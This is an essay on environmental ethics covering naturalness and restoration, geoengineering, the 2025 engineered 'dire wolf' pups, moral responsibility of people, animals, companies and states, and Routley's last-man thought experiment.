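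He asks for fairly little on this basis. He grants that diseases are natural and bad, that turning barren land into something richer may be good, that cleaning a river so fish can live there again is worthwhile, and that other considerations can outweigh naturalness. If he is right, people have a reason to leave wild places alone, and the wilder the place, the stronger the reason. They would also have a reason to repair the wild places they have damaged, but they could not justify new damage by promising to repair it.

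### Katz on artefacts and domination

The American philosopher Eric Katz (1993), in *Artefacts and Functions*, starts by contrasting a hammer with a mountain lion. A hammer exists because somebody had a use for it. Mountain lions keep down the number of deer, but nobody designed them to do so, and Katz follows the philosopher Andrew Brennan in calling natural things "intrinsically functionless". People can use natural things, but the use comes from the people.

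Katz tests the distinction on sustainable forestry, a harder case for him than clear-felling because most environmentalists like it. Chris Maser, a former US government scientist, had proposed that foresters stop running plantations and redesign forests on ecological principles. Katz objects that Maser still describes the forest as a factory for raw materials. He adds that even a forest planted only to replicate a natural one would exist because of the foresters' plan. Once people intervene, Katz writes, "there is no longer a natural system to be preserved". In a 1992 essay he called the restoration of nature a "big lie" for the same reason.

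Katz then borrows from Immanuel Kant, who held that people must never treat one another merely as means. Artefacts exist only as means to someone's ends. Natural things exist apart from human projects, so Katz thinks people can regard them as ends in themselves. Managing a forest stops it from developing in its own way, which he calls domination.

Katz weakens his argument by admitting that parents can plan a child without making the child an artefact, since this means something can owe its existence to a human intention and still not be a tool. He could reply that a child has no assigned function, but a wetland that people restore for the sake of its birds and then leave alone seems more like a child than a hammer.

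The charge that people dominate nature is also hard to combine with the claim that nature has no purposes. A tyrant dominates people by thwarting what they want, but a river has no wants to thwart. Katz says that domination blocks "self-realization", but he denies that all self-realization is good and gives no rule for when people may intervene. In a later paper, he conceded that treating nature as analogous to a human subject raises questions about the foundations of his view.

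If Katz is right, the main duty is restraint. He accepts farming, engineering and medicine in general, which he thinks people need to flourish, but he opposes extending human purposes to things outside human society. It is less clear whether he can recognise a duty to repair.

### Vogel's reply

Steven Vogel (2003), in *The Nature of Artifacts*, rejects Katz's sharp line between nature and artefacts. He asks why, if humans are a natural species, their products should fall outside nature when those of every other species don't. Callicott makes the same point about beavers, but it shows only that artefacts are natural in the broad sense. As Keeling says, someone can accept that humans are part of nature and still value some things for their non-human origin.

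Vogel's other replies, which concern what artefacts are like, are stronger. Katz holds that an artefact's purpose comes entirely from its maker. Vogel answers that "every artifact has more to it than its creators intended", a passage quoted by the philosopher Christopher Preston in *Beyond the End of Nature* (2012). A gardener who sows carrots also gets weeds. Farmers breed sheep for wool, but the sheep have their own drives to feed, flee and reproduce. Precisely engineered artefacts also behave in ways their makers did not intend. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in the US state of Washington, shook apart in the wind in 1940. Vogel calls the gap between what the builders wanted and what they got the artefact's "nature".

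A restorer may scatter wildflower seed at random or hope that a beaver will turn up in a new wetland. Katz describes such projects as imposing a human design, but these designs deliberately leave what happens next undecided.

Vogel adds that a builder never supplies the forces that make a thing work. Concrete sets and batteries charge by themselves, and decay begins before the work is finished. Mill had made the same point about engineers. Vogel thinks recognising this should make people humble about what they can control and honest about what they have already changed.

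These points refute the idea that a restored marsh is only a tool. They don't show that it is as valuable as the marsh it replaced, since a forged Vermeer also fades and cracks in ways the forger never planned. A car park also changes in ways its builders never planned, so Vogel's gap can't explain why anyone would prefer a marsh to a car park. If Vogel is right, naturalness creates no duty of restraint, but people would still have ordinary duties about the consequences of what they build and a duty to build modestly.

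Katz (2002), in *Understanding Moral Limits in the Duality of Artifacts and Nature*, kept the distinction between artefacts and natural things but placed it on a spectrum. In *Thinking Like a Mall* (2015), Vogel also objects to this version because the spectrum still has humans at one end, and he asks why nobody measures naturalness by distance from shrimp or beavers. One answer is that people, unlike beavers, use the spectrum to decide what they themselves should do, so they have reason to track their own influence.

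### What people may do besides leave

Katz advises that "as much as possible, we humans leave nature alone", and he compares this to the respect a visitor shows a painting. Ned Hettinger (2008), in *Nature Restoration as a Paradigm for the Human Relationship with Nature*, thinks this advice suits designated wilderness but can't apply to the whole planet, because people have to live somewhere and use something. Vogel makes the same complaint about Elliot's hope that people will eventually enter restored places only as careful visitors, arguing that people are not visitors on Earth.

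Hettinger also finds Katz inconsistent. Katz says that cleaning up a damaged place is better than leaving it damaged. But if every intervention makes a place more artificial, nature gains nothing from the cleaning, and Katz can recommend it only because it benefits people. It would follow that people should leave an oil spill alone when cleaning it up costs them more than they gain. Hettinger thinks this is plainly wrong, and his counterexample is the grey wolf. People had exterminated wolves in Yellowstone National Park, and bringing them back strengthened the species and arguably the whole ecosystem. Katz once likened restoration to putting furniture over a stain in the carpet. Roger King (2019), in *On the Ethical Significance of Ecological Restoration*, replies that the animals in a ruined marsh have a great deal at stake, unlike a stained carpet.

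Hettinger only partly agrees with the restorers. Some say people must now manage and restore the entire Earth, but he answers that slightly more acid rain in Yellowstone doesn't make restoration necessary there. He also doubts that restoration can be humanity's main positive role in nature, because it depends on people having done damage first.

### Independence as a guard against treating everything as a tool

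J. Michael Scoville (2023), in *On the Concept of Independent Nature*, tries to keep what was right in Katz's worry without drawing a sharp line between the natural and the human-made. On this account, nature is independent to the extent that other living things and ecosystems act and respond in their own ways, even where people are present. Scoville uses a test from the philosopher Jan Deckers, which measures how closely a thing's development resembles what could plausibly have happened without human influence. By this test, reindeer in some farmed herds are fairly natural because they differ little from their wild relatives. Wild animals near Chernobyl, changed by radiation, may be less natural, and mosquitoes genetically modified to control disease are the least natural of the three.

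Scoville says that a high score doesn't prove that something is valuable, and that anyone who thinks it does still has to argue for it. He argues that people who mourn the loss of independent nature are mostly worried about a world in which everything has become a resource. A tree that someone sees only as lumber loses its connections with the soil and the birds. Cutting trees down isn't always wrong, because the wood may go into a house that people cherish, built by people who looked after the forest. Scoville objects to regarding the tree as nothing more than lumber, and to changing the world so quickly and extensively that little is left that isn't there for human use.

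This position is more defensible than Katz's, though it relies less on naturalness. Treating a dairy cow as a mere tool would be objectionable even though the cow is largely a product of breeding. Independence is better understood as a sign that people haven't yet turned a place entirely to their own ends. A duty based on independence would limit the pace and scale of engineering while allowing repair.

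### Whether managing the climate makes the Earth an artefact

Katz applied his argument to the climate in *Geoengineering, Restoration, and the Construction of Nature* (2015). He writes that deliberate interference with nature turns the world into a garden or a zoo that people must manage continually. Preston examines this idea for solar geoengineering. The two best-known methods are spraying sea water to brighten clouds and putting sulphur particles into the stratosphere, as the eruption of Mount Pinatubo did. By one estimate, brightening clouds would take about 1,500 ships working continuously.

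According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, philosophers usually count something as an artefact only if someone made it intentionally. A path that feet have worn between a kitchen and a vegetable patch is not an artefact, but an identical path made on purpose is. Global warming is an unintended result of human activity, like the worn path, whereas an engineered climate would be intentional. For this reason, Preston says that an engineered climate could be artificial in a way that today's climate is not.

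But that doesn't make the whole Earth an artefact. A pacemaker sets the rhythm of a patient's heart without turning the patient into a device. Solar geoengineering would likewise put one quantity, the sunlight that reaches the ground, under human direction, while volcanoes, evolution and most of the weather would continue unplanned. How artificial the planet becomes also varies with the test used. If artificiality depends on intention, a deliberately cooled planet is more artificial than an accidentally heated one. By Deckers's test it could be less artificial, since plants and animals might live more as they would have without people.

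Preston gives further reasons not to equate "artificial" with "bad". Solar panels and jet skis are both artefacts, but environmentalists feel very differently about them. He also takes two views of an engineered climate from Vogel, and the more hopeful one treats it as the largest restoration project ever, in which Arctic ice survives and species stay where they are. Rolston, normally a defender of wild nature, told Preston that such schemes would arrange for nature to continue, "albeit with a solar shield that is an artifact".

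The worrying view relies on the same gap between plan and result. People welcome unexpected flowers in a meadow but not unexpected changes in rainfall over a continent, and nobody can confine an experiment in the stratosphere. The climate scientist Phil Rasch told the US Congress that geoengineering is "a gamble". Preston concludes that the real moral issue is whether people should take on responsibility for the climate of the whole planet, with no place left where they could stop asking whether they were succeeding. That worry hardly depends on whether the planet counts as an artefact, so an engineer with no interest in wild nature could share it.

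### The wolves of 2025

In April 2025 the Texas company Colossal Biosciences presented three pups named Romulus, Remus and Khaleesi as the first dire wolves in more than 12,000 years. Dire wolves were large American predators that died out around the end of the last ice age. The company's scientists had recovered DNA from an ancient tooth and skull and compared it with grey wolf DNA. They then made 20 edits to 14 genes in grey wolf cells, and 15 of the edits copied dire wolf variants. For the pale coat they chose changes they considered safe in grey wolves, because the dire wolf's own variants might have caused deafness or blindness. They cloned the edited cells, and domestic dogs carried the pups.

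Specialists immediately disputed calling Colossal's pups dire wolves. Colossal estimated that dire wolves and grey wolves share 99.5 per cent of their DNA, but in a genome of about 2.4 billion letters, that leaves roughly 12 million differences. In 2021, Angela Perri and colleagues had found that the two lineages split more than five million years ago. Beth Shapiro, Colossal's chief scientist, argued that an animal can be classified as a dire wolf if it looks like one. The canid specialists of the International Union for Conservation of Nature replied that the pups were neither dire wolves nor acceptable stand-ins for them. Shapiro later described them, more accurately, as grey wolves with 20 edits.

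Elliot's forger matched the original in every detail, whereas the pups are more like an existing painting retouched in 20 places. Even an exact genetic copy would lack a dire wolf's history, including the pack that would have taught it to hunt. On Elliot's view, making such animals isn't necessarily wrong, but counting them as compensation for a lost species is a mistake. The mistake has practical consequences, because it lets people apply the mining company's argument about the dunes to animals. Soon after the announcement, the US interior secretary, Doug Burgum, welcomed the pups as a sign that innovation could do more for endangered species than regulation.

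Katz's view fits the case badly. He says living artefacts, such as domesticated animals and engineered species, have no place in an environmental ethic, so he would tell people not to make the pups but would offer little guidance on how to treat them. Vogel's point about sheep is much more helpful. Colossal made the pups to demonstrate its technology, but they get hungry and frightened for reasons of their own, and their keepers owe them decent care for the same reasons they would owe it to any wolf. On Vogel's view, the pups' origin creates no further duty. Scoville's concern about independence applies mainly to how the pups live, since they are in a fenced reserve where people feed them, and Colossal had no plan to release them.

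It is also doubtful that anyone owed the dire wolf a restoration. Its large prey disappeared at about the same time, and nobody knows how much human hunters contributed. The red wolf is a better candidate for repair, because hunting and habitat loss nearly wiped it out and at most a few dozen survive in the wild. Along with the pups, Colossal announced four clones of wild canids from the Gulf Coast with red wolf ancestry. If the clones' descendants ever helped red wolves breed in the wild again, Elliot could still say that something was missing from the wolves' history, but that would be a small loss compared with having no red wolves.

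## Why people can be held responsible and volcanoes cannot

### The excuse argument

Colossal Biosciences has had to defend its decision to make the pups, whereas nobody expects the end of the ice age to defend its part in the death of the dire wolves. Someone who sees human technology as one more natural process may call this a double standard, and may argue as follows:

1. Everything people do is a natural process.
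2. It makes no sense to blame a natural process for its effects.
3. So it makes no sense to blame people for the effects of what they do.

The first premise is true in Mill's broad sense of "natural", so the doubtful one is that blaming natural processes makes no sense. Floods, volcanoes and bacteria make this seem obvious, but they are also natural in the narrow sense, so they show only that blame makes no sense where no human agency is involved. Extending the claim to people assumes that they resemble volcanoes in whatever respect makes blame pointless, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. The same reasoning would show that people cannot lie, since talking is a natural process and volcanoes cannot lie.

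The argument also isn't specific to engineering. If it excused an oil company, it would also excuse a burglar. Nor could the company complain about protesters at its gates, because their anger would be as natural as its emissions. Even Callicott doesn't accept the excuse, since he condemns today's extinctions but not the mass extinction of 65 million years ago.

A more careful defender of the argument would explain why nobody blames volcanoes. One explanation is that Pinatubo had to erupt, given the state of the magma beneath it. If earlier causes determine human decisions just as strictly, perhaps nobody should blame people either. This version doesn't depend on an ambiguous word, and philosophers have argued about it for centuries.

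### Spinoza and the hard determinists

The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza thought that human decisions do follow from earlier causes in this way. In the preface to *Ethics Part 3, On the Origin and Nature of the Emotions* (1677), he complains that most writers imagine man "as a kingdom within a kingdom", disturbing the natural order and having absolute control over what he does. When people behave badly, these writers mock or curse them for some mysterious flaw. Spinoza answers that hatred, anger and envy follow from the same necessity as everything else, and he proposes to study them as though they were lines, planes and solids.

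Spinoza still distinguishes between doing something and undergoing it. He says that people act when their own nature is enough to explain what happens, and that they are passive when they are only part of the cause. He also did not think that excusing people meant putting up with them. He wrote to Henry Oldenburg that a man driven mad by a dog's bite is excusable, but that others are right to suffocate him.

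Determinism is the view that past events make everything that happens afterwards inevitable. Hard determinists accept it and conclude that nobody is ever truly responsible for anything. In *The Bounds of Freedom*, the British philosopher Galen Strawson argues that the conclusion holds even if determinism is false. People do what they do because of the way they are mentally, so to be ultimately responsible for their actions, they would have to be ultimately responsible for the way they are. They would need to have chosen it, and they could only have done so based on preferences they already had. They would need to have chosen those preferences too, and so on back to early childhood, when heredity and experience had already made them a certain way. Randomness in the brain wouldn't make them responsible either, because nobody is responsible for a random event.

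Suppose an executive approves a coal mine because she cares more about dividends than about droughts. She did not make herself, from nothing, into a person with those priorities, and it is hard to see how anyone could. However, Galen Strawson denies responsibility only in a very demanding sense, one that would make people deserve praise or blame without qualification. He accepts that people can be fully responsible for what they do in another important sense.

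People who deny that anyone deserves blame can also support regulation. Derk Pereboom, an American philosopher who holds this view, points out that health officials may quarantine people with a dangerous disease without blaming them for being ill. A government could close the mine for the same kind of reason. If hard determinism is true, the executive does not deserve blame, but she is still subject to regulation and can still have a duty to behave differently from now on.

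### What determinism leaves in place

Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible even if determinism is true. Many of them, including John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, explain control as responsiveness to reasons. A refinery manager controls a leak if she would repair it on learning that it was poisoning the neighbours, or at least could recognise that as a reason to repair it and act on it. Mount Pinatubo had no such control over its eruption, because no information about the villages below could have delayed it. This difference remains even if determinism is true, because it depends on what kinds of causes affect the manager, not on whether causes affect her.

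The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen gave the best-known objection. If determinism is true, the manager's choice follows from the laws of nature and the state of the world before she was born. She has no say over either, so she seems to have no say over the choice. Compatibilists reply that she has a say over it as long as it depends on her own judgement, whatever caused that judgement. Both sides can agree that the manager differs from the volcano, but they still disagree about whether the difference is enough for her to deserve blame.

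P. F. Strawson (1962), Galen's father, tried to get around this deadlock in *Freedom and Resentment* by starting from the feelings people have towards one another in ordinary life. If someone treads on a person's hand, it hurts as much whether they did it by accident or out of contempt, but only the contempt causes much resentment. He calls feelings such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness reactive attitudes, because they are responses to the goodwill or ill will that people show.

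P. F. Strawson asks when people set resentment aside. Sometimes they accept that the offender didn't know what he was doing, or that somebody pushed him. They still expect goodwill from him and accept that he never lacked it. In other cases they decide that the offender is only a child, or is severely deranged. They may then take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, in which they manage, treat or train someone but don't seriously quarrel with him.

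Determinism would not let anyone plead ignorance or abnormality, because it doesn't imply that people never know what they are doing and can't imply that everybody is abnormal. Being part of nature is no better as a plea. A manufacturer who says that nobody could have known about the damage to the ozone layer is offering a real excuse, but one who says that factories are as natural as volcanoes is not, because that has no bearing on what it knew or on its attitude to other people.

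P. F. Strawson adds that people could not, in practice, give up reactive attitudes altogether. According to Hieronymi's *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* (2020), critics often read this as the core of his argument. On that reading the argument would be weak, because people may be unable to stop doing something unfair. These attitudes are also an unreliable guide to who deserves them. In IAI's interview *Animal Morality*, the philosopher Mark Rowlands notes that medieval courts tried animals and executed those found guilty. Usefulness isn't enough to justify blame either, since scolding can work on a dog. People need some account of what makes blame appropriate.

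### What a moral agent needs

Most accounts of moral responsibility require some version of three abilities. A moral agent can understand reasons, including the objections of those it might harm. It can foresee, at least roughly, what its actions will do. And it can control its behaviour, changing it in response to those reasons and forecasts.

| | Grasp of reasons | Foresight | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
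| Volcano | None | None | None |
| Cyanobacteria | None | None | Automatic responses, for example to light |
| Beaver | No evidence of any | Little | Flexible behaviour, but not guided by reasons |
| Chimpanzee | Disputed | Short-range | Considerable, but perhaps not guided by reasons |
| Child of three | Beginning | Short-range | Weak |
| Company | Yes, through its staff and procedures | Often good | Good over its own operations |
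| State | Yes, through its officials and institutions | Often good | Varies with its power and politics |

The volcano and the bacteria are easy cases. People say that a volcano was to blame for a disaster, but Jonathan Bennett distinguishes two senses of "blame" in *Accountability (II)*. A ship's officer can blame a faulty compass for an accident, meaning that the compass caused it. In the stronger sense, people can blame only what they believe to be a person.

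Unlike a volcano, a beaver clearly does things. The course notes *Christine Korsgaard* summarise the American philosopher's view that animals act and don't merely react. A cat may be clever about how it chases small, scurrying things, but instinct determines that it chases them. Beavers seem to build in a similar way. The Swedish zoologist Lars Wilsson found that they would pile material against a loudspeaker playing the sound of running water, although there was no water to hold back. A beaver can repair a dam skilfully, but nothing suggests that it could decide against building one for the salmon's sake, as in Rolston's joke about a building permit.

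Children acquire the three abilities gradually, so any line between children who are responsible and those who aren't is partly arbitrary. In 1993 an English court convicted two ten-year-old boys of abducting and murdering a toddler, but Rowlands thinks they were too young to be responsible, even though their motives were evil. Adults have a reason to treat children, but not beavers, as slightly more responsible than they are, since children learn to answer for themselves partly by having to do it.

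### Animals that may act for moral reasons

*Letting Animals Off the Hook* (Delon 2024) collects cases in which animals seem to care about one another. In Chile, a dog ran into heavy traffic and dragged an injured dog off the road. At a busy road in Uganda, dominant male chimpanzees helped females and young cross. An elephant researchers called Grace tried to help the dying leader of another family.

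Rowlands argues that some such animals are "moral subjects", which act for moral reasons although they aren't responsible for what they do. He starts from the idea that emotions can be right or wrong about the world. If one dog is upset by another's suffering, and its distress isn't misguided, then the suffering is bad. The dog doesn't need to be able to think that the suffering is bad. Its distress is still a response to that badness, and when the distress moves it to help, Rowlands counts this as acting for a moral reason. To be responsible, an agent must also understand what it is doing and be able to evaluate the consequences.

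Korsgaard would say that a dog's kindness isn't moral motivation. Her *Précis of fellow creatures* (2022) says that humans are aware of the considerations that move them, can evaluate them, and can change what they do as a result. She doesn't rank people above other animals for this, because she thinks it makes no sense to judge animals by standards that don't apply to them. In *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality* (2010), she calls the human ability normative self-government, which means being moved by the thought that one ought to do something. Korsgaard's *A Kantian Case for Animal Rights* distinguishes this ability from intelligence, so a very clever animal could still lack it.

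Rowlands objects to the idea that examining a motive gives a creature control over it. If a dog lacks control because its motives simply move it, then a person who examines a motive has control only if they also control the examining. The same question then arises about that control, and so on without end. This resembles Galen Strawson's regress, and if it succeeds, it threatens human responsibility as well as the contrast with dogs. A compatibilist can answer that control never required an uncaused first step, and that someone who examines a motive and drops it for a good reason has all the control that responsibility needs.

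Another objection to Korsgaard comes from evolution. Callicott follows Darwin in arguing that reason could only have developed in creatures that already lived in close, cooperative groups. These groups needed some rudimentary ethics to hold together, so he concludes that ethics can't depend entirely on reason. Korsgaard can accept that sympathy came first, because her claim is about the thought of what one ought to do. She speculates that this thought began when our ancestors turned their dominance instincts inwards and started giving themselves orders. Both accounts treat moral agency as a product of evolution, so neither has to set humans apart from nature.

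Delon thinks that Rowlands's middle category is unstable. On one popular theory, which owes much to P. F. Strawson, people are responsible for an action if it expresses goodwill, ill will or a lack of concern. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery even though he believes this is wrong. Readers praise him because he responds to the fact that Jim is a person and a friend. If Huck deserves praise without having reasoned his way to the right answer, it is unclear why Grace doesn't. Rowlands must either accept that some animals are responsible or admit that they act for moral reasons only in a thin sense. Ring, in *The Moral Agency of Animals*, also argues that Rowlands is wrong to deny animals responsibility. Schrynemakers (2022), in *Animal Morality*, defends a position closer to Rowlands's, in which animals control their behaviour but can't see their reasons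 as reasons.

Huck does differ from Grace in that someone could have argued with him, and he argued with himself. Some philosophers suggest that animals are responsible to their own species, as when dogs or wolves enforce the rules of play, but not to people. That seems a sensible compromise, though Delon warns that calling animals responsible could harm them, since experiments suggest that people care less about animals they see as dangerous. Even on the most generous view, these animals respond to companions whose distress is in front of them, and a beaver that floods a meadow has no idea that it has harmed the voles.

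### Companies and states

The American philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a company can be a moral agent because it has a procedure for making decisions, even though it can't feel ashamed and, as critics have long complained, can't be punished as a person can. His example is an oil company that joins a uranium cartel. The directors may vote for various private reasons, but if the vote follows the company's rules and policies, the company has joined, for reasons of its own.

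Christian List and Philip Pettit developed this idea in *Group Agency* (2011), using cases like this one. Three directors agree to fit a safety device only if the danger is serious, the device works and the company can afford it. Ann doubts that the danger is serious, Ben doubts that the device works, and Carl doubts that the company can afford it, so each of them would vote against buying it. But if the board votes on the three points separately, each point passes by two votes to one, and the company buys the device. A group that tries to reason consistently can end up with judgements that are not simply the sum of its members' judgements.

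List and Pettit think a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces morally significant choices, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it carries out. They argue that if we refuse to blame groups, nobody will answer for some harms. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized after leaving the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the manslaughter case collapsed because prosecutors could not show that any one senior person had been grossly negligent.

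The main objection, which Manuel Velasquez pressed against French, is that only people act. A company can't sign or pour anything except through its staff, so blaming it may protect the guilty and punish shareholders and cleaners who did nothing wrong. This is a good reason to blame individuals as well where there is evidence against them, but it doesn't explain who should answer for a failure like the ferry's, in which many small faults combined. In practice, courts give orders to companies directly. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered the oil company Shell to cut emissions from its operations and products by 45 per cent by 2030. An appeal court threw out the figure in 2024 but agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions.

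States pass the same tests. They have procedures for making decisions, scientific advisers who forecast the results, and police and tax offices to carry the decisions out. They outlast the people who run them, which is why a new government inherits its predecessor's treaties and debts. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that states have legal duties to protect the climate, and that a state which breaches them may have to pay compensation. States vary in how much they control, since a small island state can do almost nothing about the world's emissions and a large state can do a lot.

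### Whether humanity can be responsible

Warming is the combined work of billions of people, most of whom have never met. *Collective Responsibility in the Anthropocene* (Luo, 2024) quotes the German philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that in an age of powerful technology "it is the aggregate, not the individual doer or deed that matters". But French denied that an aggregate could be an agent. He contrasted organisations such as companies with collections such as the people waiting at a bus stop, who have no way of deciding anything together. By this test humanity is a collection, because it has no procedure for turning its members' opinions into a decision, and nobody can object to it and get an answer.

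The American philosopher Dale Jamieson uses a stolen bicycle to show why it is hard to assign blame for climate change. If Jack steals Jill's bicycle, everyone knows whom to blame. Jamieson then imagines that many strangers, acting independently, each take one part of it. In another version, Jack lives centuries before Jill and uses up the materials needed to make her one. Causing climate change is like all of these at once, so people don't find the culprit, the victim and the clear link between them that they are used to.

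People can still be responsible for harm they cause together. If a hundred strangers knowingly take part in a theft, each of them commits a small theft. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong nevertheless argues that an ordinary driver does nothing wrong by taking a car out for fun on a Sunday, because no flood or heatwave depends on that one trip. John Nolt replied by dividing the total harm from climate change among emissions, and estimated that an average American's lifetime emissions cause the serious suffering or death of one or two people. The estimate is rough, and it spreads the harm evenly across emissions, which Sinnott-Armstrong would question. However, he agrees that the driver has a duty to press the government for better laws.

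Several proposals replace the missing agent with duties to create one or to act through existing ones. In 1970 Virginia Held described strangers who could help someone in danger only by organising themselves. She argued that they can be to blame for failing to organise, even though they weren't yet a group when they failed. Eight billion people can't organise themselves on the spot, but governments already have ways to act together. The world's states can act somewhat like a single agent on ozone. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority of the member states can tighten the limits on chemicals that the treaty already controls, and the change binds the rest. States can hardly act this way on climate, because the annual United Nations climate conferences never agreed on general voting rules, so they mostly decide by consensus and a few governments can block a decision.

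Luo takes a different approach, drawing on the political theorist Hannah Arendt's writing about Germany after the Second World War. Arendt distinguished personal guilt from the political responsibility people have as members of a community, even for things they did not do. Luo extends this responsibility to all of humanity and across generations. The difficulty is that the German state had acted in its citizens' name, whereas nothing acts in the name of humanity. The extension makes more sense as a duty to cooperate from now on than as a judgment about the past.

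Saying that "humanity" caused the warming can also hide large differences in who contributed to it. In a 2024 report, the think tank InfluenceMap traced 80 per cent of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement between 2016 and 2022 to the output of just 57 companies and states. Their customers burned most of the fuel, so the producers don't bear all the responsibility, but each of them has a procedure for making decisions and can receive complaints. An account of responsibility for the warming can start with them and with governments, without first settling whether humanity is an agent.

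### Agency without a mind

If a company can be responsible without a mind of its own, perhaps moral agency doesn't require a mind. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders defended what they called "mind-less morality" in 2004. They count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without outside prompting, and can revise its own rules in response to experience. Such an agent is a moral agent if its actions can do good or evil. A computer program could qualify, and people could hold it accountable by repairing, disconnecting or deleting it. Floridi and Sanders don't call the program responsible, because they reserve that word for agents with the appropriate mental states.

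Critics such as Deborah Johnson reply that without intentions there is no moral agency. A population of cyanobacteria, for example, has no intentions, but it interacts with the sea, grows and divides by itself, and changes how it works through evolution, so it arguably meets all three conditions. It also poisoned much of the life around it. Calling the bacteria accountable for this would mean only that they caused harm and that somebody might want to stop them. People already have words for that, and they would still need a separate idea for someone they can reason with.

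List is more demanding. In a 2021 paper he compares companies with artificial intelligence (AI) systems, since both can pursue goals and affect society without being human. He tentatively suggests an AI system could be responsible if it could recognise moral reasons and act on them, as he thinks a well-organised company can. Until then, he would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes work only if some person or firm had agreed to be liable for them. One reply is that a company understands an objection only because somebody who works there does, and a machine contains no such person. List's supporters can answer that it is enough for the whole system to respond properly to the objection. List himself thinks consciousness would matter less for whether the machine is responsible than for how much people might owe it.

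## Whether anything without a mind can be owed moral concern

A company may be able to answer for what it does without having a mind, but whether anything without a mind can be owed something is a separate question. Almost everyone agrees that babies count morally, and most people think dogs do too. People disagree about trees, species, forests and rocks. Some try to settle the question quickly by arguing that nothing would matter if nobody cared about anything, so only beings who can care matter. That argument moves from a claim about where value comes from to a claim about what has it.

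### Where values come from and what has them

Even if all value comes from beings who value things, it doesn't follow that only those beings have value. Every thought comes from somebody's mind, but people can still think about the Moon. Likewise, a forest's value might come from the people who care about it, even though they care about the forest rather than themselves.

The philosophers Richard and Val Routley, who later took the surnames Sylvan and Plumwood, worked this out in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism* (1979). They set out the argument they reject roughly as follows:

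1. The preferences of valuers determine what has value.
2. The interests of valuers determine their preferences.
3. The valuers are human beings.
4. So human interests determine what has value.

The Routleys think the argument fails at the second step. They give the example of an environmentalist who works to save a wilderness he never expects to see. The preference is his own, but it doesn't serve him. Egoists make the same mistake when they argue that people are always selfish because they always act on their own preferences. Most philosophers reject that argument because a person can prefer someone else's good. The Routleys find it curious that the same philosophers accept it when the human species takes the place of the individual.

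A defender of the argument could answer that the environmentalist has an interest in knowing that the wilderness exists. But if everything a person cares about counts as one of their interests, the conclusion is only that people value the things they care about.

The Routleys also argue that some things must be valuable for their own sake. If medicine matters only because it produces health, and health only because it produces something else, the chain has to end somewhere. People who find intrinsic value too mysterious to ascribe to a forest usually ascribe it to human happiness without noticing. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses intrinsic value altogether, but it doesn't show that forests have it.

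Valuing something for its own sake also doesn't mean owing it anything. In 1965 the philosopher H. J. McCloskey wrote that even the last person in the universe might have a duty to preserve a great painting, but that the duty would not be owed to the painting.

### Routley's last man

Richard Routley made the last person example famous in *Is There a Need for a New, an Environmental, Ethic?*, a paper for a 1973 congress in Bulgaria. He wanted to refute the principle that people may do as they like as long as they don't harm others and are unlikely to harm themselves irreparably. Barkley and Seckler, two American writers on economic growth, had attributed this principle to Western liberalism.

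Lamb (2018), in *The Last Man*, quotes the original case. A man has survived "the collapse of the world system" and goes about "eliminating, as far as he can, every living thing, animal or plant". He can do it painlessly, Routley adds, "as at the best abattoirs". The argument has two premises:

1. If the liberal principle is correct, the last man does nothing wrong, because there is nobody else for him to harm.
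2. The last man does something wrong.
3. So the liberal principle is not correct.

Routley then varied the case. In the last people example, a large population knows that radiation has made everyone infertile. These people humanely kill every wild animal, empty the seas of fish, farm all the arable land and replace the forests with quarries or plantations. They may do this because they believe it will bring salvation, because it meets reasonable needs, or because it keeps everyone too busy to worry about extinction. In the great entrepreneur example, the last man runs automated factories and, to raise output, scraps his cars soon after selling them to a dummy buyer. Routley remarks that an industrial society run this way "looks rather like ours". In a fourth case, whalers hunt the blue whale to extinction without harming any human being.

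Lamb accepts that the argument is valid but thinks people often claim too much for it. It shows at most that the liberal principle is inadequate and that morality needs some environmental grounds for judging actions, without identifying those grounds. Routley's 1973 paper never mentions intrinsic value. Routley tentatively suggested widening the principle to cover harm to people who would be affected if they were there, but he wasn't satisfied with that either.

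The Routleys brought in intrinsic value in 1980. Since there won't be any future people, the destruction can't be wrong on the grounds that it deprives them of something useful, so it seems that the living things must matter for their own sake. Lamb draws a more modest conclusion, that the example shows many readers that they already value parts of nature for their own sake. It takes a further argument to show that they are right.

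The original case is also a weaker test than it seems, because the last man kills animals. Even a painless death deprives an animal of the rest of its life, so someone who thinks only sentient beings (those that can feel pleasure or pain) matter could condemn him for the animals' sake. The Routleys recognised that a case against this view would need a place without sentient creatures. The cleanest version therefore has the last man alone on Earth with a forest, an axe and no animals.

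### Three ways to resist the example

Perhaps the problem is the bad character the last man shows. The American philosopher Thomas Hill developed this reply in 1983 after a wealthy man bought a house, cut down its garden and an old avocado tree, and covered the ground with asphalt. Hill asked what sort of person would do that, and answered that it would be someone who lacks humility, gratitude and sensitivity. This answer doesn't require the tree to have any value of its own.

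Routley's last people seem designed to block this reply, since they aren't wanton or cruel. Lamb points out that Callicott overlooked this in 1979 when he described them as acting out of bitterness. Attfield (2008) raises a further problem in his introduction to *The Ethics of the Environment*, an anthology that reprints Routley's paper. If it is wrong to behave like a vandal, something must make vandalism wrong, and the value of what the vandal destroys is an obvious candidate.

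Hill could reply that an attitude can be bad without a valuable victim. A man who enjoys stabbing a lifelike doll seems disturbed even though the doll loses nothing. Gratitude to nature is harder to explain. In *The Value of Nonhuman Nature*, Altshuler imagines that John helps him move house. Altshuler would be less grateful if he learned that John only wanted to spend time with his friend Jamie, because gratitude responds to people's intentions. Nature has no intentions, so it is unclear what would make gratitude to it appropriate. Altshuler proposes that people have direct obligations only to one another, and that these give them an indirect obligation to experience nature as if it obliged them.

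The example removes every future person, but the reader remains as a hidden valuer. Altshuler notes that readers may still have future people in mind when they judge the case. They may also imagine looking at the ruined planet and react to a view that nobody will ever have.

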